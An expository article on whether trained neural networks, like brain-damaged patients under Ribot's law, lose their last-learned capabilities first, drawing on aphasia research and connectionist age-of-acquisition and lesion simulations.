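# Which capabilities are lost first when trained networks are damaged or ablated

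## The claim that what is learned last is lost first

Since the nineteenth century, doctors and psychologists have suspected that people with brain damage first lose what they learned last, and keep longest what they learned earliest. This reverse-order claim began as a description of patients with dementia and head injuries. Researchers have since asked whether it also holds for artificial neural networks, which gain their abilities over the course of training and lose them unevenly when someone deletes part of the network, compresses it or trains it on something else.

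In both brains and networks, the effect of learning something early is hard to isolate because what is learned early usually has other properties that could protect it. The words a child learns first, for example, are also mostly common, simple and much practiced. If a person keeps those words after a stroke, any of these properties could be the reason, and when the words were learned might have no effect.

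### Ribot, Jackson and Jakobson

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot gave the claim its best-known form in 1881, in *The Diseases of Memory*. He found a sequence of loss in physicians' accounts of dementia. Patients first forget recent events. Then they lose older knowledge, such as professional skills and foreign languages, and their personal memories fade from the latest years back to childhood. Feelings last longer than ideas, and habits go last. Some patients who have lost their judgment and affections still dress themselves, eat at regular hours and play cards well. Ribot called this the law of regression, and summed up its first step as the paradox that "the new dies before the old". Most people now call it Ribot's law.

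He also proposed a test. If the law holds, lost memories that return should do so in the opposite order, the most stable first. His best case was an army officer who fell from his horse on December 1 and forgot the previous two days. About ten hours later, the officer clearly remembered a foot injury from before the fall and vaguely remembered visiting Versailles the day before it. The next morning he could recall what he had done in Versailles and the letter he had found on returning home, but his memory of the morning of the accident did not return. Ribot admitted that he had searched hard and found few similar cases.

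Ribot argued that recent memories are weak because they made a faint impression, have been repeated little and connect to few other memories, whereas old ones have been repeated hundreds or thousands of times. He thought it childish to picture memories lying in the brain like geological strata, with disease stripping them off from the top. Only one of his reasons depends on the order of learning itself, namely that a child's earliest impressions fall on nerve elements that are still "virgin". The category of memory he considered most durable also fits rather badly with a law based on when things were learned, since a patient who can still dress himself learned to do so in childhood but also practiced it yesterday.

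The law describes memory loss fairly well. In people who had electroconvulsive therapy, newer memories were impaired but memories at least four years old were not. Rats with lesions to the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories, kept a fear learned 50 days before the operation but lost one learned the day before. However, not every patient with amnesia shows this pattern, and theorists disagree about its cause. Some models reproduce it by making memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus.

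Ribot saw his law as one instance of a wider principle, and he credited the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson with showing that principle in detail. Jackson saw nervous disease as evolution run backward, a process he called dissolution. *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* set out this doctrine in 1884. *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes his picture of a nervous system with three evolutionary levels, each representing again what the level below it represents. In this picture, disease removes the higher, complex and voluntary functions first and the simple, automatic ones last. This order follows complexity and the history of the species, which need not match the order in which any one person learned things. Jackson's other major idea, the focal lesion, became a cornerstone of bedside neurology. It is also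 hard to reconcile with a single order of loss, because an injury in one spot removes whatever function that spot performs, high or low.

In 1941, the linguist Roman Jakobson claimed that children acquire the sounds of speech in a fixed order and that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, lose them in the reverse order. *The Phonological Development of Mandarin Voiceless Affricates in Three- to Five-Year-Old Children* outlines the order of acquisition. Vowels, stops such as *p* and *t*, and nasals such as *m* come early, while fricatives such as *s*, affricates such as *ch*, and liquids such as *l* and *r* come late. The early sounds are also easier to articulate, and most of the world's languages have them.

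Romani, Galuzzi and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing phoneme frequency, age of acquisition, and loss in aphasia*, tested this directly in Italian by comparing how often each sound occurs, how early children master it and how often patients get it wrong. Complexity shaped the errors of patients with apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning the movements of speaking, but not the errors of patients whose difficulty was with the sound structure of words. Romani and colleagues concluded that the principles of complexity are rooted in articulation. Berent, in a reply, treats it as still unknown whether such patterns come from abstract rules of language or from the difficulty of hearing and saying the sounds. Either way, the finding is a problem for the simple form of the reverse-order claim. If a sound is hard to say, and that is why children learn it late and patients with apraxia get it wrong,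 then difficulty explains both orders.

Studies of whole words support the claim better, though imperfectly. The main measure is age of acquisition, the age at which a person first masters a word. According to *Corpus-based age of word acquisition*, Rochford and Williams did the earliest research in this area and found that the age at which children could name a picture predicted which names gave aphasic patients trouble. *Hemisphere Representation of Early and Later Acquired Words* (2025) repeats the general finding that words learned early resist brain damage better. It also discusses a possible but disputed explanation, that early words are represented in both halves of the brain and late words mainly in one, which would give early words a spare copy.

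There are two reasons to doubt the claim. First, age of acquisition and frequency are correlated, so a study that leaves one out can attribute its effect to the other. Morrison, Ellis and Quinlan argued that earlier studies had done this by attributing the effect of age of acquisition on picture naming to frequency. Second, some patients do not fit the claim. *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?*, a review of 130 cases, describes the evidence on words as mixed and cites cases of aphasia in which later-learned words were easier to retrieve. It also reports that Tschirren and colleagues found no overall difference between the two languages of people who had learned the second one late, although the age of learning did affect how they handled syntax.

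### What a trained network is

Networks are appealing for testing this claim mainly because researchers can retrain them with the words in a different order, which they cannot do with a patient who learned those words in childhood.

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training means giving the network an example, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many such steps, the weights hold everything the network has learned. The connectionist networks that psychologists built to imitate patients had perhaps 100 to 300 units. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) set out to damage language models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights.

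Developers train a language model in phases. In pretraining, by far the longest phase, the network is trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection. Developers often continue this training on a narrower selection, such as one with more mathematics or code. They then fine-tune the network in a shorter phase, using examples of the behavior they want, such as following instructions. Frequently they also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and training reinforces whatever earned a high score.

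Thousands or millions of weights contribute to a network's answer to a question such as what the capital of France is, and the same weights contribute to other answers too. A little damage therefore usually makes the network somewhat worse at many things instead of deleting one thing cleanly, a pattern called graceful degradation. For the same reason, Ribot's objection to geological strata applies to networks. Later learning does not lie on top of earlier learning, where damage would reach it first. If networks do lose late material first, the cause must be some difference in how strongly or how widely the weights store it.

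### Three meanings of "learned later"

A network may learn a capability late because developers introduced the data for it late, as can happen in staged training, where the data changes over time. The network may also take a long time to master a capability even though the data mixture never changed and included relevant examples from the first step. Or developers may add the capability in a later phase, such as fine-tuning.

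These similar-sounding versions of one idea can produce different orders within a single network. For example, an invented model might have three capabilities and 100,000 steps of pretraining.

| Capability | First examples | Mastered | Phase that trained it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | Step 0 | Step 80,000 | Pretraining |
| Naming the ministers of a new government | Step 50,000 | Step 55,000 | Pretraining |
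| Answering in numbered lists | Step 0 | Step 20,000 | Fine-tuning, after step 100,000 |

The ministers came last by when the data arrived, multiplication by when the model mastered it, and numbered lists by training phase. The model could continue a list early on, because web pages are full of them, but only fine-tuning made lists its usual way of answering. The reverse-order claim therefore leads to three different predictions about what this model will lose first, and an experiment that confirmed one would count against the other two.

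The historical versions of the claim also differ in why something is learned late. Ribot's patients forgot recent events, which they could not have learned about before they happened. Jakobson's version concerned speech sounds that children hear from birth but are slow to master.

When the training mixture stays fixed, the point at which a network masters a capability depends on how rare the capability is in the data, how hard it is, and whether it requires another skill first. Any of these might also make the capability fragile, so a link between late mastery and early loss is weak evidence that timing itself matters. Staged training is a better test, because the experimenter can introduce one of two equally difficult sets of training material before the other, then reverse the order in a second network. Even then, the earlier set gets more total practice unless the experimenter equalizes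 the amount. Fine-tuning is even harder to interpret, since it differs from pretraining in the amount of data and usually the goal, as well as in timing.

### Four ways to lose a capability

"Lost" also needs a careful definition. The crudest way to lose a capability is random damage, also called a lesion, which changes weights or units in a way unrelated to learning. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe five common methods: cutting a share of the connections, adding random noise to the weights, removing a share of the units, adding noise to the units' activations, and shrinking all weights by the same factor. In each method, a single number, the dose, sets the severity.

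Guest and colleagues found that the choice among these methods sometimes matters, although modelers had long assumed it made no real difference and early comparisons had supported them. In a network trained on routine sequences of actions, every method except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. They also tried twice to replicate an earlier model of knowledge about animals and artifacts, in which cutting connections impaired naming of both kinds, while adding noise to the weights impaired naming of animals most. One replication succeeded and the other failed. With an older set of training items, cutting connections harmed artifacts more than animals. The pattern came from statistical properties of the items, including how many features each kind had. The order of loss can therefore depend more on the training set than on the damage.

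Compression closely resembles random damage. Engineers prune a network by setting weights to zero, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits, and the better methods use sample text to find changes that do little harm. In targeted ablation, researchers instead switch off chosen units, attention heads or layers, often because they suspect that these perform a particular function. Their choice largely determines which capability is lost first. The other losses are more informative, because any skill that relies on the missing part will also fail, regardless of when the network learned it.

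Further training can destroy a capability without any damage to the network. When a network is trained on new material without the old, its weights change to fit the new material, and it often loses much of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It appears to be the opposite of Ribot's law, since the older learning is lost while the newer is kept. Anyone defending the reverse-order claim must either limit it to damage or show that, among the older capabilities, the most recently learned are still lost first.

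In unlearning, developers train a network further or edit its weights directly to remove chosen knowledge while keeping everything else. A network that no longer gives the right answer may still hold most of what it needs to give it. All four kinds share this problem, but it stands out in unlearning because removal is the goal.

The classic test of whether lost material has left something behind is savings. If the material comes back faster than new material can be learned, some of it must have remained. Ribot concluded that some latent aptitudes must have remained in patients who seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it extremely quickly. He did not count re-education as good evidence for his law, though, because the law needed memory to return on its own. Testing a network for savings requires comparing old material with new, since a well-trained network may learn any similar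 material quickly. Suppose a list of facts took 1,000 training steps to learn and takes 200 to relearn after damage. The old list has left a trace if a new list of equal difficulty takes 900 steps, but there is no sign of one if the new list also takes 200.

### Measuring the order

Researchers find the order in which capabilities are lost by damaging a network at increasing doses, testing every capability at each dose, and comparing how fast the scores fall. Random damage needs to be repeated, because two lesions of the same severity hit different weights. Wang and Bagci found that accuracy on the same test differed by a median of about 12 percentage points between two runs of the same kind of damage at the same dose, so a single lesion could easily put two tasks in the wrong order.

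Guessing is a less obvious source of error. A network that has lost all its abilities still scores about 25% on questions with four options, but about zero on questions where it must write the answer itself. Scores on the four-option test therefore have less room to drop, which makes the ability being tested look more resistant to damage than it is.

Correcting for guessing can change which of two tasks appears more fragile. Suppose damage lowers a model's score from 85% to 55% on a four-option test and from 90% to 54% on a free-answer test. By raw scores, the free-answer task appears more fragile, since it lost 36 points and the four-option task lost 30. But the four-option scores include lucky guesses. If the intact model can answer 80 of 100 questions without guessing, it gets 5 of the other 20 right by chance, which makes 85. If the damaged model can answer only 40, it gets 15 of the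 other 60 right by chance, which makes 55. It has therefore kept 50% of the answers it could give without guessing. Guessing adds nothing on the free-answer task, where the model kept 60% of its correct answers, so after the correction the four-option task appears more fragile.

The general formula divides what is left above chance by what there was above chance to begin with:

$$c(d) = \frac{a(d) - \kappa}{a(0) - \kappa}$$

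Here $a(d)$ is accuracy at dose $d$, $a(0)$ is the intact network's accuracy, and $\kappa$ is the chance level. In the example, $c$ is (0.55 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25) = 0.50 for the four-option task and 0.54/0.90 = 0.60 for the other. Wang and Bagci set $\kappa$ to $1/k$ where the model sees $k$ options, count yes/no questions as having two options, and use zero for everything else.

Fragility is the speed at which this corrected score falls as the dose rises. Wang and Bagci turn it into one number per task by fitting

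$$c_m(d) \approx \exp(-n_m h(d)),$$

where $h(d)$ is a strength of damage common to all tasks and $n_m$ is the fragility of task $m$. Taking logarithms of the two scores in the example gives 0.69 and 0.51, so the four-option task is about 1.4 times as fragile as the free-answer one. The fit leaves out scores very close to 1 or to 0, since a task that has hardly changed, or has already sunk to chance, carries little information about speed.

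The correction assumes that a network without the answer picks evenly among the options, which is not quite true. In Wang and Bagci's damaged models, the most frequent of three wrong options drew 48–62% of the errors, whereas uniform guessing would give it a third. If the right answers to a test tend to be common words, a damaged model will score above nominal chance even if it has lost the answers. A rough correction is still much better than none. Wang and Bagci could recompute 13 published rankings of which tasks fail first, and in nine of them the reported gap shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

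## Age of acquisition in small networks, before and after damage

The psychologists who first looked for age-of-acquisition effects in neural networks worked mostly with intact ones. They wanted to explain why healthy adults recognize and produce early-learned words faster than late-learned ones. Their results are also relevant to damage, because if an intact network already stores early items better, a lesion may merely reveal that difference.

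### Adding words late

In the 1990s, several researchers doubted that a network could show an age-of-acquisition effect, because catastrophic forgetting should erase its early items once training moved on to others. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, replied that people keep encountering early words as they learn later ones, as when a child who learns *giraffe* at four still hears *dog*. They therefore added patterns to the network's training at different times, and kept training it on the early ones after adding the late ones.

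Their network had 100 input units, 50 hidden units (the layer between input and output) and 100 output units. Each input pattern had about a fifth of its units switched on at random, and the correct output was the same pattern with a tenth of its values flipped. In work of this kind, a pattern represents a word, and the distance between the network's output and the correct output represents the time a person needs to say it.

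Early patterns gained a lasting advantage even when the late ones entered training only slightly later, and a late pattern had to be extremely frequent to make up for it. Early patterns also get more practice in this design. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, used the same network and added the late patterns after 750 of 5,000 passes through the training set, which gave the early ones about 18% more presentations by the end. But if extra practice were the whole explanation, a late pattern that appeared much more often should have overtaken the early ones easily.

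### How early items become entrenched

Ellis and Lambon Ralph put the effect down to a loss of plasticity, meaning that the network becomes harder to change as it learns. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, trace this loss to one factor in the training rule. Backpropagation, the standard method for training these networks, changes the weight between a hidden unit and an output unit by

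$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - a)\,a(1 - a)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the activation of the hidden unit, $a$ is the activation of the output unit, $t$ is the correct value (0 or 1), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant. The factor $a(1-a)$ is the slope of the S-shaped curve that turns a unit's total input into an activation between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the weights are small and random, so every output is near 0.5, where the slope of the sigmoid is at its maximum, 0.25. The first patterns therefore cause large weight changes. As the network learns them, its outputs move toward 0 and 1, and the slope drops to 0.09 at an output of 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99.

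Suppose a new pattern now requires an output unit to be on, while the network holds that unit at 0.02. The error is 0.98, close to the maximum, but the slope is only 0.0196, so their product is 0.019. In the untrained network, the same unit would have started at 0.5, with an error of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25, for a product of 0.125. The late pattern therefore gets less than a sixth of the correction, despite having almost twice the error.

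Hidden units follow the same curve, so the correction shrinks again as it passes back through any hidden unit that early learning has pushed close to 0 or 1. Training on the early patterns also continues. If a weight change helps a late pattern but increases the error on early ones, the next pass pushes the weight back. The late pattern therefore mostly has to rely on a hidden layer shaped by other patterns. Ellis and Lambon Ralph examined the hidden activations and found that the network differentiated late items less effectively than early ones.

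This lasting influence of early items on the weights is usually called entrenchment. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan place it on a scale with critical periods, the stretches of early life after which an animal or a person can no longer learn certain things. If plasticity disappears, the network can't learn late items at all, and if it only declines, the network learns them less well.

The network's plasticity falls because of what it has learned, not because time has passed. A network left idle for 750 passes would be as easy to train as it was on the first. On this account, when an item arrived matters only as a rough guide to how much the network had already learned. Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne (2019) present this account alongside another explanation of why early experience lasts, in which what the learner has already stored shapes later representations. Both explanations could easily be true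 of the same network.

### Measuring acquisition instead of imposing it

Adding words late in training is a fair model of how someone born in 1950 learned the word *email* as an adult, but most words that children learn at different ages are around them the whole time. To model this second case, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson (2000), in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, included all patterns in the training set from the first step. They defined a pattern's age of acquisition as the pass on which its error first fell below a threshold.

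Smith and colleagues' first network had 20 input units, 15 hidden units and 20 output units, and had to reproduce 200 random patterns. The threshold for acquisition was a total squared error of 2, or 0.1 per output. Across ten runs, age of acquisition correlated with final error at 0.749, so patterns that the network learned earlier tended to have lower error at the end of training.

The slogan is stronger than the experiment can support. Training stopped once 98% of the patterns had passed the threshold, so the last patterns to pass finished with an error just under 2, while the first had much longer to improve. This difference alone explains some of the correlation, but probably not all of it. When Smith and colleagues divided the patterns into fifths by age of acquisition, the groups' average errors stayed in the same order even as the curves began to level off.

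A bigger problem is that the experimenters didn't assign the ages of acquisition, so strength of learning could cause both early mastery and low final error. Smith and colleagues found some evidence of this themselves. The patterns that most resembled the rest of the training set tended to be acquired first, and resemblance accounted for about 30% of the variation in age of acquisition.

They did separate age of acquisition from frequency, at least statistically. In a second experiment, a few patterns appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as words do in English. Age of acquisition then correlated with final error at 0.668, the logarithm of frequency at −0.730, and the two together at 0.794. Frequency alone therefore explained 53% of the variation in final error (0.730 squared), and adding age of acquisition raised this to 63% (0.794 squared).

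The two measures were less strongly correlated in the network (−0.283) than they typically are for English words (−0.6).

Smith and colleagues also varied how predictable the task was, from copying each pattern exactly to producing an unrelated one. Age of acquisition predicted final error at all eleven levels. Frequency made no independent contribution until the patterns were almost 40% consistent. These networks used a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which cancels the factor $a(1-a)$ at the output units but not at the hidden ones. Patterns mastered early still had lower error, so sluggish output units cannot fully explain the link.

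### When the early advantage washes out

Random patterns have nothing in common, so a network that learns one gets little help with the next. English words share spelling patterns, so a child who can read *cat* and *dog* hardly needs to learn *cog* or *dot*. If what the network learned from early items also applies to late ones, the loss of plasticity might not put the late items at a disadvantage.

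Zevin and Seidenberg based their objection on this point. They also thought earlier researchers had conflated two properties of a word: its cumulative frequency, which is the total number of times the learner has encountered it, and its frequency trajectory, which is how those encounters are distributed over time. Words learned early usually have a higher cumulative frequency, so to show that early learning itself matters, researchers have to hold cumulative frequency constant and vary only the trajectory.

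Zevin and Seidenberg trained a network to pronounce 2,891 one-syllable English words over a million trials. Of the 108 test words, half were "early" words, which appeared about 41 times each in the first 100,000 trials and about 4 times each in the last 100,000. The other half were "late" words, with the pattern reversed. By the end of training, the early words had appeared 198 times on average and the late words 196 times. Zevin and Seidenberg ran the network ten times and swapped the two lists between runs, so every test word was early in some runs and late in others.

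The early words had lower error at first, but the lead disappeared, and both groups ended with an average error of 0.50. This does not seem to be because an advantage from early practice canceled out one from recent practice. Zevin and Seidenberg found that the same words did no worse when they appeared at a steady rate throughout training than when they followed either of the uneven trajectories.

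They then tried to bring the effect back. Using words with odd spellings, such as *beige* and *phlegm*, did not work, but removing all overlap between the early and late lists did.

| Simulation | Test words | Overlap between early and late words | Early words at the end | Late words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 regularly spelled words in a large vocabulary | High | Error 0.50 | Error 0.50 |
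| 2 | 48 oddly spelled words in a large vocabulary | Some | 85% correct | 85% correct |
| 3 | 68 words and no others | None | Error 0.74 | Error 1.13 |
| 4 | The same 68 words, sorted into different lists | High | Error 1.13 | Error 1.13 |

In Simulation 3, no letter appeared in the same position in both lists. One list had words like *cob* and *hog*, the other words like *bad* and *pan*. The early words kept their advantage even though the late ones appeared roughly thirty times as often by the end of training. In Simulation 4, Zevin and Seidenberg sorted the same words so that the lists shared letters and sounds, and the advantage disappeared.

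This is because overlap greatly reduced the practice needed to learn a late word. Without overlap, the network needed 270 presentations to learn a late word and 242 to learn an early one, so earlier learning had made later learning slightly harder. With overlap, it needed 52 for a late word and 262 for an early one.

The final errors are a little harder to reconcile with the idea that entrenchment limits how well late words are learned, because late words finished at 1.13 in both simulations. Only the error of the early words differed, and it was lower when they shared nothing with the late list. Perhaps late training altered weights that the early words also relied on, except when the two lists were separate.

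Toward the end of Simulation 2, when the early words had become rare, the network began to unlearn them despite their entrenchment. A few extra trials were enough to stop the decline.

Zevin and Seidenberg attributed Ellis and Lambon Ralph's strong effect to their use of random patterns with random flips, which a network can only memorize one by one. They still expected the effect in tasks where one item carries little information about others, such as learning the names of objects and faces, but doubted that it mattered much for reading an alphabetic script.

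Lambon Ralph and Ehsan tested this division directly. Their network trained on 100 patterns from the start and 100 more added later, and a quarter of the patterns appeared ten times as often as the rest. They repeated the experiment, varying how the outputs related to the inputs. The effect of entering early was largest when the two were unrelated, like the sound of *dog* and the animal. It was smaller when the output was a copy of the input, or nearly so. It was tiny, though still statistically reliable, when the patterns were built from recurring parts, as written words are.

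People behaved much the same way. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan had one group of students name pictures of 80 nouns and another group read the nouns aloud. The students named pictures with early-learned names 226 milliseconds faster, about a fifth of the average naming time. The early-learned words had no reliable advantage in reading. Frequency mattered mainly for the late-learned words, which suggests that a word learned early enough depends less on later practice.

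The early patterns in this network still got more total practice than late patterns of the same frequency, the flaw Zevin and Seidenberg had set out to remove. *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges* (Mermillod, 2012) combined the two approaches by varying the frequency trajectory in networks for both reading and picture naming. When the pairings were arbitrary, early experience entrenched the links, and later changes in an item's frequency had only a minor effect.

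The effect of age of acquisition on reading networks remains in dispute. Monaghan and Ellis (2010), in *Modeling reading development*, gave a reading network a vocabulary that grew gradually, as a child's does, and found that it learned early words more robustly than late ones. The size of the advantage depended on how consistently the words were spelled. But the effect is small when all the words are present from the start and total practice is equal, as in Zevin and Seidenberg's first two simulations.

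### Damaging the network

In these studies, "more robustly" usually means with lower error in an intact network, not with greater resistance to a lesion. Still, the loss-of-plasticity account predicts that if the hidden layer separates late items less well, a disturbance of a given size will be more likely to cause a wrong output for a late item than for an early one. Ellis and Lambon Ralph's further simulations of their network included lesions, as well as changes to vocabulary size and learning rate.

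In *Interactions between Frequency Effects and Age of Acquisition Effects*, Munro and Cottrell (2001) asked whether the time at which a network acquires an item predicts how much damage the item can withstand. This question is very close to the reverse-order claim.

The training patterns came from ten prototypes, each a random string of 100 zeros and ones. Flipping a few digits of each prototype produced ten exemplars, for a total of 100 patterns in ten clusters. The network had to reproduce each pattern through a hidden layer of 40 units. It trained only on the exemplars, not on the prototypes, which were roughly the averages of their clusters. The chance of drawing a given exemplar on any trial rose in even steps from about 0.0002 for the rarest to 0.02 for the most common.

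A pattern counted as acquired the first time at least 95 of the 100 outputs came within 0.2 of their correct values. After 100,000 presentations, Munro and Cottrell damaged the network by letting only some of the 40 hidden units reach the output. They recorded the smallest number of units the network needed to reproduce each pattern. A pattern that needs 38 units is fragile because losing three destroys it, while one that needs 30 can survive losing ten.

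Earlier-acquired and more frequent patterns tended to need fewer units, though the range was narrow. The average exemplar needed 36.3 of the 40 units and the average prototype 34.3, so losing about a tenth of the hidden layer was enough to break a typical exemplar. Munro and Cottrell do not specify how they chose which units to silence, or whether they repeated each lesion with different units. This could matter a good deal, because the averages are only two units apart.

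Munro and Cottrell then used a regression to estimate how much age of acquisition and frequency each contributed with the other held fixed. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if a factor had no effect, was 0.011 for age of acquisition and 0.033 for frequency. They took this to mean that the influence of age of acquisition was almost three times as strong.

That factor is the ratio of the two p-values, which do not measure the size of an effect. A p-value depends on how large the estimate is relative to its uncertainty, and that uncertainty depends on the number of patterns and on how strongly the two factors are correlated. If these were ordinary two-sided tests, the estimates were about 2.5 and 2.1 standard errors from zero, so the two factors look almost equally well supported. Determining which had the larger effect would require knowing how many more hidden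 units a pattern needs when each factor changes by a comparable amount.

Munro and Cottrell were cautious in their conclusions, writing that the fits were not very tight and that the p-values were too high to count as significant. The second point is strange, since both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But another of their results, which they thought might be the strongest in the paper, does give good reason for caution.

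For each pattern the network acquired, frequency multiplied by age of acquisition was roughly 190. This product is approximately the number of times the pattern had been presented when the network acquired it, so the network needed about 190 presentations to learn a pattern, whether they came quickly or slowly. A pattern with a frequency below about 0.0019 would not be presented that many times before training ended, and the nine rarest patterns were below that frequency. The network failed to acquire eight patterns, all among the eleven rarest.

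Age of acquisition in this network was therefore little more than the inverse of frequency. A pattern with frequency $f$ has an age of acquisition of about $190/f$, so a regression on both effectively compares $f$ and $1/f$ as predictors. Extra practice usually helps rare patterns a lot and common ones only slightly. If that is true here, $1/f$ will fit the results better than $f$, and age of acquisition will appear to have its own effect even if timing has none.

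Munro and Cottrell's "head start" condition was a better design for separating the two. They first trained the network on only ten exemplars, one from each cluster, and added the other ninety later. (They give two lengths for this first phase, 5,000 and 10,000 presentations.) The network learned nine of the ten within the first 2,000 presentations and never learned the tenth, which was the least frequent.

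Munro and Cottrell do not report whether these ten patterns need fewer hidden units than equally frequent patterns that arrived later. They plot robustness against age of acquisition and frequency within the condition, and note that the two were again highly correlated. The prototypes fared slightly worse than in the condition without a head start. The network acquired them later and needed an average of 35.75 hidden units to reproduce them, up from 34.22.

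Training on the ten prototypes first made no significant difference either, although Munro and Cottrell had expected that learning these general forms early would give the exemplars a firmer base. In another condition, they reversed the activity of a few hidden units during the early phase. The network acquired prototypes much faster but lost those of the rarer clusters, and the ones it kept could withstand more damage. The reversals had no significant effect on the exemplars.

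The prototypes in the original condition may be the most informative items in the study. The network never trained on them, yet it learned them earlier than most exemplars and could reproduce them with fewer units. Every exemplar in a cluster is a slightly distorted copy of the prototype, so each presentation of an exemplar also indirectly trained the network on the prototype. The same kind of overlap between items erased the advantage of early words in Zevin and Seidenberg's reading network. Here it made items both early and robust, which is enough for items to be lost in the reverse of the order they were learned, even if learning an item early does not itself protect it.

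Marchman found a comparable pattern in networks that were randomly lesioned before or during training on the past tense of English verbs. When the vocabulary mixed regular verbs like *walk* with irregular ones like *go*, the networks learned the irregular verbs quickly, and damage hardly affected them. Learning the regular verbs became more and more vulnerable to damage. Early learning may explain the difference, but other properties of irregular verbs could also affect how they fare under damage. Most are very common, and each has to be learned more or less on its own.

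### Naming in aphasia and dementia

These networks provide little evidence about damage, but studies of patients provide some. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan cite five studies in which age of acquisition predicted which words aphasic patients could still produce. Some of the patients had sudden injuries and others had progressive disease. One study concerned semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Another found the effect in Spanish.

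These studies concern naming, where the networks predict the largest effect. An object's name is arbitrary, so the names a person already knows help very little in learning a later one. If the network account is right, a patient who has trouble with both naming and reading aloud should show a strong advantage for early-learned words when naming pictures, but a weak one or none when reading regularly spelled words.

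Second languages are harder for the account to explain. Zevin and Seidenberg suggest that knowledge of a first language generalizes poorly to a second, so late learners should show extreme entrenchment. If so, brain damage should impair a late-learned language more than a first language. Tschirren and colleagues found no such overall difference in late learners with aphasia, perhaps because years of daily use had made up for the late start, as very high frequency did in Ellis and Lambon Ralph's network.

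The objection about total practice applies to patients as much as to healthy readers. Zevin and Seidenberg looked at several reading studies meant to compare words learned early and late that were equally frequent. The researchers had usually matched the words using counts from only about a million words of text. In larger collections, the early words were generally more common.

Zevin and Seidenberg also examined 528 words for which they had both age-of-acquisition ratings and frequency counts from texts at each school grade. Words rated as learned early were much more common in first-grade texts (r = −0.68) but only slightly more common in college-level texts (r = −0.17). A count based on adult texts therefore misses much of the practice people had with early words. In three large datasets on how fast healthy people read or recognize these words, age of acquisition explained no reliable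 variation in speed once Zevin and Seidenberg controlled for lifetime frequency, familiarity, length and similar properties. They did not run this analysis on patients.

Words learned early also tend to be easier to picture. In the same 528 words, age of acquisition correlated with imageability at −0.59. Imageability could matter more for patients with semantic dementia than for healthy readers, because a word with a rich, concrete meaning might remain available after the disease has destroyed part of that meaning. In a study that matches words on frequency alone, this benefit would look like an effect of early learning.

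People hear words such as *teddy* and *bootie* often in early childhood and seldom later, so these words could help to tell the explanations apart. If current use protects a word, patients should lose *bootie* early. If lifetime practice protects it, *bootie* should survive as well as any other word the patient has met equally often. If entrenchment protects it, *bootie* should outlast a word the patient has met equally often but only in adulthood.

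## Strength of learning as the cause of both orders

If practice protects a word from brain damage, it probably does so by strengthening the connections that store the word. Practice also helps people learn the word sooner. Words with more support, from frequent use or from similar words, would then be learned earlier and lost later. Patients and networks would lose words in roughly the reverse of the order in which they learned them, even though the time of learning would have no effect of its own on the loss.

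The idea that strength of learning causes both orders is the main alternative to any explanation based on early learning itself. Much of it can be derived mathematically for one simple type of network.

### Why a network learns strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a deep linear network learns. It has at least one hidden layer, but its units only add up their inputs, without the S-shaped curve that slows late learning in the networks described earlier. A single layer of weights could compute the same outputs, but the hidden layer changes the course of learning.

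Saxe and colleagues take the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data and divide them into separate patterns called modes. Each mode links a set of inputs to a set of outputs, and its strength, $s$, measures how much of the correlation it accounts for. (Mathematicians call the procedure singular value decomposition, and the strengths singular values.)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrate modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose a network has to learn that the two animals move, that the two plants have roots, and that each of the four has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. As groups, the animals and plants differ in all six properties, while the canary and the salmon differ in only two. If all four are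 equally common, the animal–plant mode is about 1.7 times as strong as the canary–salmon mode.

To see how one mode grows, let $w_1$ be the weight from its inputs to the hidden layer and $w_2$ the weight from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network's current version of the mode has strength $a = w_1 w_2$, which should end up equal to $s$. Training changes the two weights at the rates

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - a), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - a),$$

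where $\tau$ is a constant that gets larger as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error, $s - a$, multiplied by the other weight. At the start both weights are tiny, so even a large error changes them very little. As each weight grows it speeds up the other, until the error runs out. If the mode starts at a small strength $a_0$, with equal weights, the result is an S-shaped learning curve:

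$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Setting $a$ to $s/2$ gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at time 0.75 (approximately), a mode of strength 1 at 2.3, and a mode of strength 0.25 at 6.4. All three were in the training data from the first step, so the weak mode is late only because the network takes longer to learn it.

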